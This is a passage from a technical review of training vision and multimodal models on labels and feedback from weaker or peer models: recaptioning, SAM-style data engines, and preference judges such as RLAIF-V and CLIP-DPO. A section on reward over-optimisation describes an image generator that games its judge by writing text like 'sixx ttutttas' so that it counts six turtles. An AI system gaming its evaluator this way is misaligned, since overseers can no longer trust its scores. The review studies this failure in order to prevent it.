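The new captions often omit proper names. Those for the Boris Johnson photograph call him "a man", and Recap-DataComp-1B replaces the caption "Western Kingbird" with a description of a small grey and yellow bird. DALL-E 3's captioner sometimes left out a bird's species and sometimes invented one. Betker and colleagues blame these errors for DALL-E 3's difficulty in drawing particular species, and they blame the captioner's unreliable descriptions of position for its trouble with phrases such as "to the left of".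 Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test them by training a generator on captions from a better captioner.

CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.7% to 36.0% without original captions, apparently because it needs practice with short text like the class descriptions in the test. Many ImageNet classes are species or breeds, so missing names may have contributed, but accuracy was still only 43.3% when Li and colleagues restored the names by joining the old and new captions into one long text for every picture. Using the original caption alone for a random 10% of examples gave 58.4%. Alternating between the two captions is therefore better for CLIP than joining them, whereas joining them worked well for VILA².

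Machine captions also tend to be less varied than the original text. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) cites evidence that this is true of captions from BLIP-2, BLIP's successor, even though they match their pictures better according to CLIP. In the original BLIP experiments, more varied captions were better training data despite containing more errors. The filter rejected 19% of captions when the captioner chose the most probable wording and 25% when it chose words with some randomness, yet the student's NoCaps score was 1.6 points higher with the more random captions.

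### Which studies are weak-to-strong?

| Study | Supervisor compared with student | Common task on which to compare them? | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, base captioner | Same size | Yes, captioning | Self-training |
| BLIP, large captioner and base student | Larger | Yes, captioning | Ordinary distillation |
| VILA², repeated rounds | Same model, one round earlier | Yes | Self-training |
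| VILA², 40-billion-parameter student | Smaller | Yes, but no control with original captions | Possibly weak-to-strong |
| DALL-E 3 | A captioner, not a generator | No | Better training data |
| Recap-DataComp-1B, CLIP students | Far larger | No, CLIP does not write captions | Learning from a stronger model |
| Data Filtering Networks | Smaller | Yes, classification, but the supervisor writes no labels | Data selection |

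The 40-billion-parameter version of VILA² comes closest. According to the paper's appendix, two thirds of the 7.5 million pictures in its caption training had captions from the smaller model or its spatial specialist. It scored 75.9 on TextVQA, compared with 73.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the larger version also had a different language model and image encoder, and it later trained on questions with correct answers. Without a second copy trained on the original captions, nobody can tell how much the smaller model's captions contributed.

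The missing BLIP combination would be a cleaner test, and BLIP's code and models are public. A base captioner would learn from human captions for one batch of pictures and then caption a second batch. A large pretrained student would train on those captions alone, and another copy would train on human captions for the same pictures to give the strong ceiling. The base captioner, the two trained students and the student before this training would then all caption a third batch.

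CIDEr alone would be a poor measure of success. The untrained student might describe the pictures accurately but score badly because its wording differs from the human captions, and training on the weak captions could raise its score just by teaching it their style. People should therefore also check how many details in the student's captions are correct and how many important details are missing.

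## Drawing boxes and masks: data engines for detection and segmentation models

A detector draws a box around each object in a picture, and a segmentation model draws a mask that marks every pixel in the object. The web has a huge number of captions but very few masks, and drawing masks by hand is slow. Researchers therefore build data engines, in which they use a model to propose masks, have people or other models check them, and retrain the model on the checked masks.

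The usual measure of a mask's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical masks have an IoU of 100%.

### The three stages of Segment Anything

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known data engine. Meta built it to train SAM, a model that outlines whatever object a user indicates with a click or a box.

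1. In the assisted stage, professional annotators clicked on objects, SAM proposed masks, and the annotators corrected them with a digital brush and eraser. The first version of SAM had trained on public datasets. Later versions trained only on the new masks.
2. In the semi-automatic stage, a detector found the objects that were easy to outline and filled in their masks. The annotators added the objects it had left out.
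3. In the fully automatic stage, SAM received a grid of 32 by 32 points on each picture, plus further grids on enlarged sections, and proposed masks for every point. Nobody corrected them.

| Stage | Pictures | New masks | Time per hand-made mask | Masks per picture | Times retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 120,000 | 4.3 million | 34 seconds, falling to 14 | 20, rising to 44 | 6 |
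| Semi-automatic | 180,000 | 5.9 million | 34 seconds | 44, rising to 72 | 5 |
| Fully automatic | 11 million | 1.1 billion | None | About 100 | None |

The annotation time went back up in the semi-automatic stage because only the difficult objects were left for people.

The automatic stage relied mainly on two filters for quality control. SAM estimates the IoU of each mask it draws, and the team kept only masks with an estimate of at least 88%. To remove masks with uncertain edges, they also redrew each mask with a slightly stricter and a slightly looser cut-off for counting a pixel as part of the object, and kept the mask only if the two versions had an IoU of at least 95%.

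To check the automatic masks, annotators corrected all of the masks, about 50,000, in 500 random images. The original and corrected masks had an IoU above 90% in 94% of cases. Earlier studies put the agreement between two human annotators at 85% to 91%. This comparison somewhat overstates SAM's accuracy, because an annotator correcting an existing mask will leave small errors alone, whereas two people drawing from scratch will differ everywhere. The check also does not cover objects for which SAM drew no mask, because it only compares each automatic mask with its corrected version.

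The final SAM trained only on automatic masks and scored about half a point of average IoU below a version that also trained on all the hand-made ones. This is self-training, as in Noisy Student, but the model that drew the automatic masks had already learned from the 10.2 million masks that people helped make in the two earlier stages. That model had the same kind of image encoder as the final SAM.

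### Random edges and missing birds

Unlike a class label, which is either right or wrong, an image's masks can be wrong in several ways at once. The two most important errors are badly placed edges and missing objects, which affect a student model very differently.

Suppose five similar photographs show an egret whose body ends at pixel 100, counting from the left. The weak supervisor's masks end at pixels 95, 98, 100, 103 and 104, so they are off by 2.8 pixels on average. Three of the five masks include pixel 99, so a student that cannot predict the supervisor's errors will give that pixel a 60% probability of being egret. Only two masks include pixel 101, so its probability is 40%. If the student counts every pixel above 50% as egret, the supervisor's errors cancel out and the student's mask ends at pixel 100, the correct edge.

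They would not do so if the supervisor always drew its masks three pixels too wide on every side, because the student would learn the wide outline. On a square object 100 pixels across, that mistake lowers the IoU to 89%. On one 20 pixels across, it lowers the IoU to 59%. Average IoU can therefore be high while the masks of small objects are poor.

Suppose each photograph contains ten birds, six near and four far away. The supervisor outlines all the near birds but only one in four of the distant ones, so it finds 7 of the 10. Detector training normally treats everything without a label as background. The student therefore sees distant birds labelled "bird" a quarter of the time and treated as "background" the rest, and it learns to give them a probability of 25%. With a cut-off of 50%, it reports none of them and finds 6 birds in 10, fewer than its supervisor. Training on more photographs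 labelled in the same way would not help.

If the supervisor had still found 7 in 10 birds but missed the rest at random, the student would give every bird a probability of 70% and find all ten. The harm comes from the pattern in the missing labels, and weak detectors tend to miss small, distant or half-hidden objects.

SAM largely avoids this problem because each training example pairs a click or box on a labelled object with the mask for that object. A bird with no mask produces no example, so SAM gets less practice with distant birds but never learns to treat them as background. A model that has to find every bird without a click or box can learn that error from the missing masks.

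Masks drawn by people also contain systematic errors. Mintun and colleagues compared SAM with ViTDet, a detector trained on COCO's own masks. ViTDet had higher average precision on COCO (51.0 against 46.5), but people rated SAM's masks higher in a study on the related LVIS dataset. Mintun and colleagues suspect that ViTDet had learned the quirks of each dataset's masks, such as the absence of holes in LVIS. A student that copies the quirks of its training labels scores higher if the test labels share them.

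### SAM 2: where the human effort counted

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the data engine to video. Annotators labelled masklets, each of which is one object's mask followed through a whole clip. In the first phase, they outlined the object in every frame with SAM. In the second, they outlined it once and an early SAM 2 carried the mask forward to the other frames. In the third, they only had to add a few clicks where the full SAM 2 went wrong. The score in the table combines overlap with accuracy at the edges, and was 50.0 before the team added any of this data.

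| Data added | Time per frame | Frames edited by hand | Masklets | Score on the team's videos | Score on nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 37.8 seconds | 100% | 16,000 | 53.0 | 66.9 |
| Phase 2 | 7.4 seconds | 23% | 63,500 | 58.8 | 70.9 |
| Phase 3 | 4.5 seconds | 19% | 197,000 | 62.5 | 71.2 |
| Automatic masklets | None for drawing | None | 451,700 | 63.2 | 71.5 |

Ravi and colleagues retrained the model twice during the second phase and five times during the third. A separate group of people checked each masklet and sent the unsatisfactory ones back for correction.

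The automatic masklets were the largest group but added only 0.7 and 0.3 points, and the team left them out of the final training. One likely reason for the small gains is that people had to find an automatic masklet satisfactory before it entered the dataset, so the model could already track that object. The corrected masklets contain the cases it could not handle. Training on the 50,000 masklets with the most hand-edited frames gave a score of 66.2 on the team's own videos, against 63.7 for 50,000 chosen at random.

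The faster method was also less reliable for small objects. When the team compared third-phase masks with the careful first-phase ones, every large mask had an IoU above 75%, but only 72.8% of small ones did. Part of the difference arises because an error of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small mask much more than that of a large one.

### SAM 3: models that check other models

SAM 3 finds every object in a picture that matches a phrase such as "striped cat", so missing objects became a central problem. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking into two tasks. Mask verification decides whether each mask is good and fits the phrase, and exhaustivity verification decides whether every matching object has a mask. If any object lacks one, a person adds or repairs masks by hand.

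The data engine had four phases:

1. People did all the checking. An existing detector and SAM 2 proposed the masks, and the team collected 4.3 million pairs of a picture and a phrase.
2. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, on those human verdicts. The resulting AI verifiers took over much of the checking, and people concentrated on difficult cases. This phase added 122 million pairs, and the team retrained SAM 3 six times.
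3. They extended the data to 15 datasets and rarer concepts, adding 19.5 million pairs. They retrained SAM 3 seven times and the verifiers three times.
4. They moved to video and collected 467,000 masklets, with people working mainly on crowded scenes and tracking failures.

The verifiers roughly doubled the amount of data the engine could process. Carion and colleagues describe them as close to human accuracy, and one experiment shows how much they know that SAM 3 does not. Its measure is

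$$\text{cgF}_1 = 100 \times \text{pmF}_1 \times \text{MCC}$$

where $\text{pmF}_1$ measures how well the masks match when the object is present, and MCC, a correlation, measures how well the model decides whether it is present at all.

| Labeller | Masks match | Presence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 alone | 0.659 | 0.82 | 54.0 |
| With the exhaustivity verifier's judgement of presence | 0.708 | 0.86 | 61.2 |
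| With the mask verifier as well | 0.711 | 0.87 | 62.3 |
| People | 0.770 | 0.94 | 72.8 |

The verifiers closed 44% of the gap between SAM 3 and people. Nearly all of that gain came from the exhaustivity verifier, and using the mask verifier to remove bad masks added only 1.1 points. The exhaustivity verifier also needed more human help in unfamiliar domains, whereas the mask verifier worked well without any. Recognising a bad mask is apparently easier than noticing that one is missing.

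Carion and colleagues also kept all food and drink pictures out of the training of SAM 3 and its verifiers. They then trained SAM 3 on food pictures with three kinds of labels, mixed equally with human-checked data from other domains. Unchecked labels from SAM 3 helped a little. Labels filtered by the AI verifiers helped much more, and with enough of them SAM 3 matched a version trained on human-checked labels. So a data engine can extend to a new domain without new human labels, provided that its verifiers were trained on human labels from other domains.

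Carion and colleagues also added phrases for things that a model might wrongly think are in the picture. In shorter training runs, adding thirty of these per picture raised the combined score from 28.3 to 43.0. The masks matched about as well as before, so almost all the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

Meta's *SAM 3.1* tracks many objects jointly. According to Meta, earlier versions needed a separate pass for each object. The update affects speed and tracking in crowded scenes more than supervision.

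### OWLv2: boxes for a billion web pictures

OWLv2 relied much less on human checking. In *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023) used an older detector, OWL-ViT, to draw boxes on web pictures, and nobody corrected the boxes. OWL-ViT can search for any object named in words, so they had it look for phrases from the text accompanying each picture.

They kept a picture only if at least one box had a confidence of 0.3 or more, but kept all of its boxes above a low threshold of 0.1. A stricter threshold would have given cleaner boxes, but it would have removed most of the objects that were hard for OWL-ViT to detect, and the student would have learned to ignore them. In the example of the ten birds, if OWL-ViT gave the distant birds a confidence of 0.2, a threshold of 0.3 would label them all as background.

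After training on more than a billion examples, the student reached 44.6% average precision on the rare classes of LVIS, compared with 31.2% for OWL-ViT, the detector of the same size that labelled its data. Neither had seen human-drawn boxes for those classes. This is strong evidence for self-training on web pictures, but weaker evidence for weak-to-strong generalization, because the student was no larger than its labeller and its final training included human-drawn boxes for other classes. Those boxes did not name the rare objects, but they taught the student how to place a box.

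OWLv2 still misses a lot. Its better version scored 24.6 on the benchmark that Carion and colleagues built, compared with 54.1 for SAM 3 and 72.8 for people.

### Choices in building a data engine

The confidence threshold is the first setting to get right, and a few hundred images with every object labelled by hand are enough to start with. The experimenter can try several thresholds on these images and count false boxes and missed objects, separately for small and large objects. The experimenter can also use two thresholds and leave boxes that score between them out of the training loss, so that the student learns to treat them neither as objects nor as background.

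Human time is best spent adding missing objects, because the student would otherwise learn to miss them too. Correcting a mask edge that is two pixels off gains little if such errors are random. The SAM 2 results also support spending time on the pictures where the model fails. In video, people can label some frames and leave the rest to the model. For *SAM 2++* (2025), annotators labelled every frame of the first 1,000 videos, every tenth frame of the next 2,000 and every twentieth frame of the last 3,000. Long gaps between labelled frames are risky when objects disappear and return within them.

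The test set needs to be labelled differently from the training set. Ravi and colleagues labelled their test videos with the slow first-phase method so that SAM 2's biases would not affect its score.

Experimenters should decide when to stop by looking at the gain per round on data from outside the engine. In the third phase of SAM 2, the score on the team's own videos rose by 3.7 points, but the average on nine other datasets rose by only 0.3. Another round like that would mainly help someone who needs to label more videos of the same kind. Adding more pictures also eventually stops helping. SAM did about as well with 1 million automatically labelled pictures as with all 11 million.

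Several signs suggest that a cycle is reinforcing its own mistakes:

- The number of objects per picture falls from one round to the next, although the pictures come from the same source.
- Average IoU rises while the share of small objects found stays the same or drops.
- The verifier accepts more and more masks, but accuracy on the hand-labelled pictures does not improve.
- The student and its labeller miss the same objects on pictures that neither has trained on.

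### How close these systems come to weak-to-strong generalization

*Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar pipeline in the reverse direction, with a large model teaching mostly smaller ones. The task is to estimate how far away each pixel is. The researchers trained their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on 595,000 computer-generated pictures, for which the exact depth is known. It then labelled 62 million real photographs, and four students of different sizes learned from those labels, three smaller than the teacher and one the same size. During training, the program ignored the 10% of each picture where student and label disagreed most, since the label was probably wrong there.

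This is mainly distillation, because the large model passed on an ability that the small students lacked. After training on computer-generated images, it could handle real photographs and they could not. Yang and colleagues avoided real depth measurements because sensors fail on glass and other transparent surfaces, and models trained on such measurements make similar mistakes. On a test of transparent surfaces, Depth Anything V2 scored 83.6%, while two older models scored 25.9% and 53.5%. The models differ in other ways too, but the result fits the pattern of the missing birds, in which students keep consistent errors.

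| Case | Labeller | Student compared with labeller | Human contribution | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, final version | A version of SAM | Same kind of encoder | 10.2 million masks for training the labeller | Self-training |
| SAM 2 | People helped by SAM and SAM 2 | Newer version of the model | Correction and checking throughout | Assisted human labelling |
| SAM 3, main data | SAM 3, AI verifiers and people | Newer version of the model | Correction of difficult cases, and verdicts for training the verifiers | Assisted human labelling |
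| SAM 3, unchecked food labels | SAM 3 | Same model | None for food, much in other domains | Self-training |
| SAM 3, verified food labels | SAM 3 with AI verifiers | Weaker than the two together | None for food, much in other domains | Distillation |
| OWLv2 | OWL-ViT | Same size in the main comparison | Boxes for the labeller and for final training | Self-training |
| Depth Anything V2 | Its largest model | Smaller or equal | None in the students' labels | Distillation |

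None of these cases is pure weak-to-strong generalization. In SAM 2 and SAM 3, the main reason is that people corrected masks, and a corrected mask is no longer a weak label. Human-checked labels also improved SAM 3 more than labels made without people. In shorter runs, it scored 23.7 with public datasets alone, 32.8 with the labels made without people added, 45.5 with human-checked labels added instead, and 47.4 with both. In SAM and OWLv2, most labels reached the student uncorrected, but the student was not clearly stronger than its labeller.

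A proper test would need comparatively few resources. It could follow the three-batch design of the bird experiment, with a small detector as the weak supervisor and a large network with self-supervised pretraining as the student. People would have to label every object in the test pictures, and the experimenter should report the share of objects found at each size as well as the average precision. SAM 3 would be a poor choice of student because its training data already includes millions of masks that people helped to check.

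## Ranking answers: feedback from smaller or peer models

In SAM 3's data engine, AI verifiers judged masks they had not drawn. Researchers train large multimodal models in a similar way. The model writes several answers to a question about a picture, a judge ranks them, and the model learns to favour the better ones. The judge only has to rank answers, so it may be able to improve a model that writes better answers than the judge could.

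### Learning from pairs of answers

Suppose a model describes a photograph of an egret beside a pond twice. One description is accurate, and the other adds a rowing boat that isn't there. The judge marks the accurate description as preferred, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. Most studies then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

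Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the accurate description becomes more likely, or the one with the boat less likely, relative to the frozen copy. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to that copy.

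Feedback from smaller or peer models is usually used to reduce hallucination, where a model describes things that are not in the picture. A multimodal model joins an image encoder to a language model. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) attribute hallucination to models relying on what they know from text and neglecting the picture. For example, a model may mention a boat that isn't in a picture of a pond because ponds often have boats. Hallucination is convenient to target because a judge can check each object in an answer against the picture.

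### RLAIF-V: checking one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used openly available multimodal models as judges. Each round of training had five steps:

1. The student answered each of 4,000 prompts several times, with only the random seed changed.
2. A small language model split each answer into factual claims, left out opinions, and turned every claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clock reads about 11:20.
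3. The judge looked at the picture and answered each question. It rejected a claim if it gave "no" a higher probability than "yes".
4. The answer with fewer rejected claims became the preferred one. The team kept at most two pairs per prompt and dropped pairs whose preferred answer was too short, since the student might otherwise learn simply to write less.
5. The student trained on the pairs with DPO, then wrote new answers for the next round.

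The table below gives results after four rounds. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of answers with invented objects on Object HalBench and the percentage with any hallucination on MHumanEval, which human raters score. MMStar measures general ability.

| Model | Judge | Invented objects | Any hallucination | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, before | None | 54.5 | 67.1 | 33.3 |
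| LLaVA 1.5 7B, after | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5 | 44.5 | 35.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | None | 12.6 | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| OmniLMM 12B, before | None | 19.4 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| OmniLMM 12B, after | Itself | 4.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |

The LLaVA student ended up inventing objects slightly less often than its judge. The judge is almost five times larger and has far more general ability, so this is not weak-to-strong generalization. The student surpassed the judge only at avoiding false statements. That lead is uncertain on MHumanEval, which has 146 test items. The 8.9-point difference has a standard error of about 6 if the two scores are independent.

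OmniLMM's rate of invented objects fell by three quarters without a stronger multimodal model to learn from. The language model that split its answers into claims had learned to do so from the much larger Llama 3 70B, but this help concerned only the wording of the claims. OmniLMM itself judged whether they matched the picture. The feedback probably drew out knowledge that OmniLMM already had but did not use reliably when writing.

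The method depended on splitting answers into separate claims. When LLaVA-NeXT rated whole answers, people agreed with only 66.7% of its rankings, and a student trained on them invented objects in 53.1% of answers, hardly better than before training. When LLaVA-NeXT checked each claim separately, agreement rose to 96.7% and the student's rate fell to 20.6%. With the smaller OmniLMM as judge, the figures were 90.0% and 33.0%. The agreement rates are somewhat inflated because ties counted as agreement. All three are multiples of one thirtieth, so the sample may have been small.

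It also matters who writes the answers. In one test, Yu and colleagues replaced the student's preferred answers with human-corrected ones. These were more accurate, but the student's rate of invented objects was 25.7%, compared with 10.1% when it had written both answers in each pair. The researchers suspect the student learned superficial differences between human and machine text. Two answers from the same model share a style, so the main difference to learn from is their content.

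### CLIP as the judge

CLIP can measure how well a description matches a picture, though it cannot write one. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to rank descriptions written by much larger multimodal models. Small models from the MobileVLM-v2 family wrote several captions for each picture in their own training data. The team discarded captions with low CLIP scores, as well as long captions, because CLIP learned mainly from short ones. From the rest, they chose pairs with similar lengths but clearly different scores. Adding 50,000 pairs of answers to questions brought the total to 750,000 pairs for DPO.

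The table shows results on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark. AMBER's overall score combines performance on yes-or-no questions with a measure of invented objects in descriptions. Coverage is the share of objects in the picture that the model mentions.

| Student | Overall score | Descriptions with hallucinations (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 83.5, rising to 89.6 | 36.4, falling to 16.6 | 51.0, falling to 47.8 |
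| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 81.4, rising to 85.3 | 8.9, rising to 10.8 | 39.6, falling to 38.9 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 86.0, rising to 87.8 | 11.1, rising to 13.1 | 38.7, rising to 41.5 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 84.9, rising to 88.3 | 10.4, falling to 10.1 | 38.9, falling to 38.0 |

LLaVA improved at both tasks. The MobileVLM students improved almost entirely on the yes-or-no questions, and two of them hallucinated in more of their descriptions than before.

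All four students also got better at naming the main object in a picture. On ImageNet, the largest MobileVLM rose from 37.7% to 50.1%. But the CLIP judge, which came from the Data Filtering Networks project, is an unusually good classifier. A judge can be smaller than its student and still be stronger at part of the task, so this improvement looks more like distillation than weak-to-strong generalization.

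CLIP is less suited to judging counts and positions. It learned to match whole pictures with whole captions, which it can often do from the objects alone. "An egret to the left of a heron" and "a heron to the left of an egret" mention the same birds, so CLIP may score them almost the same. It may also score "three egrets" and "four egrets" almost the same.

A preliminary test by Ouali and colleagues is consistent with this. They had GPT-4 add one error to each of 1,000 accurate captions in three ways: inventing an object, changing an attribute or changing a relationship. LLaVA assigned the false caption a higher probability than the accurate one in 61, 76 and 119 cases respectively. CLIP ranked the accurate caption higher in 83% of the cases with invented objects, but in only 59% for the type of error it detected least well. Guessing would give 50%. The test had no separate category for counting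 errors.

The choice of CLIP model also affected whether feedback helped or hurt. The smallest MobileVLM scored 81.4 on AMBER before training. Its score fell to 79.8 with an older ViT-L/14 as judge, but rose to between 84.3 and 85.3 with three other judges.

### Calibrated self-rewarding

Zhou and colleagues combined CLIP's judgement with the student's own. The student writes an answer sentence by sentence, with several candidates for each sentence. Each candidate $s$ gets the score

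$$R(s) = 0.9\,R_I(s) + 0.1\,R_T(s)$$

where $R_I$ is CLIP's similarity between the sentence and the picture, multiplied by 100, and $R_T$ is the probability that the student gives to the whole sentence. The search continues from the best and the worst candidates. The complete answers with the highest and lowest totals then form a pair for DPO.

As printed, the formula gives the student's own judgement almost no influence. If each of a sentence's 20 words has a probability of 80%, $R_T$ is only about 0.01, while a typical $R_I$ might be 25. The published average rewards are about 0.5, so the code probably rescales the scores, and anyone reusing the method would need to check how.

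After three rounds, the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions with invented objects fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. Two more rounds lowered it to 18.3%, but scores on other benchmarks had stopped improving. For the 13B version, the share fell from 48.3% to 28.0% even though its descriptions got longer, so shorter descriptions don't explain the drop.

CLIP's contribution is harder to measure. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the 7B student's rate from 40.8% to 21.0%, but a simpler method without CLIP, in which LLaVA chose the better of two of its own answers, reached 24.0%. With 500 test pictures, the 21.0% and 24.0% rates each have a standard error of nearly two points, so the difference between them could be chance. CLIP's benefit was clearer for the 13B student, whose rate was 28.0% with CLIP and 37.0% without it.

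The CLIP judge also used an image encoder matched to the student's own. It could therefore teach the student to pay more attention to what the encoder detects, but probably not to notice anything the encoder misses. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reviews a wider group of methods that includes *Calibrated Self-Rewarding*. Many of them use a model's confidence in its answers as the reward, which is risky when the model is confidently wrong about the picture.

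### Feedback from GPT-4V

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-4V. Twelve models, including GPT-4V, answered 82,400 prompts, with at least four models answering each. GPT-4V then rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the picture and ethical problems. Its overall preferences agreed with people's 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other.

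Training on GPT-4V's preferences raised Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score on the MME benchmark from 1,439 to 1,540 and its reasoning score from 363 to 397. This is ordinary distillation from a stronger model, and the first version of the work, *Silkie* (2023), describes the method as distilling preferences from GPT-4V. GPT-4V rated its own answers 4.70 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.90 for Qwen-VL-Chat's.

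The student learned more from the ratings than how to write like GPT-4V. When Li and colleagues always marked GPT-4V's answer as the better one, the perception score fell to 1,210, partly because the student gave detailed answers where the test required short ones. They also warn that GPT-4V may rate long but inaccurate answers too highly.

Yu and colleagues compared the GPT-4V preferences with an equal amount of their own data, which LLaVA-NeXT had ranked. LLaVA 1.5 invented objects in 37.9% of answers after training on GPT-4V's preferences and in 20.6% after training on LLaVA-NeXT's. This does not show that LLaVA-NeXT was the better judge, because GPT-4V ranked answers from many models, while LLaVA-NeXT ranked answers that LLaVA 1.5 had written itself. Having both judges rank the same answers would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of where the answers came from.

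### Steering image generators with small reward models

An image generator can also learn from rankings. ImageReward and PickScore are comparatively small models trained on people's choices between generated pictures. Given a prompt and a picture, each returns a score that estimates how much people would like the result. These scores can guide much larger generators, even though neither model can generate images itself.

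*CANDOR* (2026) describes how this works in Flow-GRPO, a common training method. The generator makes a group of $G$ pictures for one prompt, and the reward model gives picture $i$ the score $R_i$. The program then calculates the picture's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R) + 0.0001}$$

The mean is computed over pictures for the same prompt, and the standard deviation over the whole batch. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A penalty discourages the generator from moving too far from its original version.

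Suppose four pictures of an egret score 0.20, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.22, and the batch's standard deviation is 0.02. Their advantages are about −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. If the scores later differ by only a tenth as much, and the standard deviation shrinks in proportion, the advantages stay almost the same. The generator then learns just as strongly from these smaller differences, which may be errors in the reward model.

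### When the reward rises and the pictures get worse

Continued training can raise the reward model's scores while people like the pictures less, a problem researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Something similar happened in the text experiments, where students trained for a long time learned their supervisors' errors. But a generator can also produce new pictures that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

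*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an image generator that was rewarded when a vision-language model judged that its picture showed the requested number of animals. The generator learned to write text resembling the number instead. One picture has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the vision-language model treated the text as evidence that there were six.

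Other failures are less obvious. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that over-optimised generators tend to make similar pictures with heavily saturated textures. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024), aggressively optimising for ImageReward made the pictures less realistic, as measured by FID. FID does not always match human judgement either, so human ratings are better evidence. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), human raters judged pictures from a generator trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore to be of lower quality than those from Stable Diffusion 3, the model it started from.

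Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Stopping early** ends training before the pictures deteriorate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that this leaves the cause untouched. Choosing the moment also requires some measure of quality other than the reward.
- **Better calibrated rewards** reduced the problem in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024).
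- **Comparing pictures in pairs** avoids magnifying small differences in score. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes one such method, Pref-GRPO, along with GRPO-Guard, which changes how the program limits each update.
- **Preserving diversity** is part of GARDO, which also adjusts the strength of the penalty for leaving the original generator. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), another method kept more varied styles and backgrounds than two older ones at about the same reward, though this evidence comes from comparing example pictures.
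- **An adversarial reward**, from a reward model that trains against the generator, improved the pictures in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, but some bias remained.

None of these makes a fixed reward model safe to optimise indefinitely. Fresh human ratings during training are still the most direct check.

### When checking is easier than answering

The best explanation for why weak feedback can be useful is that checking a claim is often easier than writing a whole answer. Suppose a student and its judge are both right about 90% of individual claims. If the student's errors are independent, it will write a ten-claim description without a mistake only about 35% of the time. Suppose the judge then compares two ten-claim descriptions, one accurate and one with two false claims. On average it rejects 1 claim in the accurate description and 2.6 in the other, so it will usually rank them correctly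 despite its errors.

The RLAIF-V comparison supports this explanation, since the same judge did far better with separate claims than with whole answers. The test is imperfect because the judge gave yes-or-no probabilities for claims but rated whole answers on several criteria at once.

The explanation also predicts that feedback should fail when checking a claim is as hard as answering the question. If the question is how many turtles are in a picture, a judge has to count the turtles to check the answer "eight". Splitting the answer into claims does not help, and a judge that cannot count will give poor feedback. CLIP's trouble with some kinds of error fits this pattern. A judge can check a claim only if it can perceive the relevant detail, and judges that cannot see the picture at all are an extreme case.

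Counting false claims also does not penalize a description for omitting something in the image, such as a bird. Coverage fell for three of the four students in *CLIP-DPO*. With an earlier method, HA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5's coverage fell from 51.0% to 33.6%, so much of its apparent improvement may have come from saying less. Omissions were a problem in the SAM 3 experiments too, where noticing missing objects was harder than recognising bad masks.

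Finally, a judge that is reliable on ordinary answers may be unreliable on answers a student has learned to tailor to it. The garbled turtle text is the clearest example. RLAIF-V collected new answers each round but kept the same judge, so its four successful rounds do not show that many more would be safe.

A direct weak-to-strong test would reverse the model sizes in RLAIF-V. LLaVA 1.5 7B would check claims written by LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and one copy of the larger model would train on that feedback. A second copy would train on human rankings of the same answers to give the strong ceiling. People would then score both copies, the untrained 34B model and the 7B judge on new pictures, with separate results for invented objects, omissions, counts and positions.

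## Judging answers about images or sounds the supervisor cannot perceive

A **modality-blind supervisor** writes or judges answers about an image, sound or video that it cannot perceive, unlike the judges that ranked answers for RLAIF-V and CLIP-DPO, which could see the images. The supervisor works from text, such as human-written captions, the student's own answer or a debate between two models.

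### Lack of access and lack of ability

A small classifier that mislabels an egret as a heron in a dim photograph lacks ability, whereas a large language model that never receives the photograph lacks access to the evidence. The language model may have far more knowledge of birds than the classifier, and a description that mentions the bird's white plumage may be enough for it to rule out a grey heron. Better descriptions can therefore make the language model a more accurate supervisor, while the classifier needs better training.

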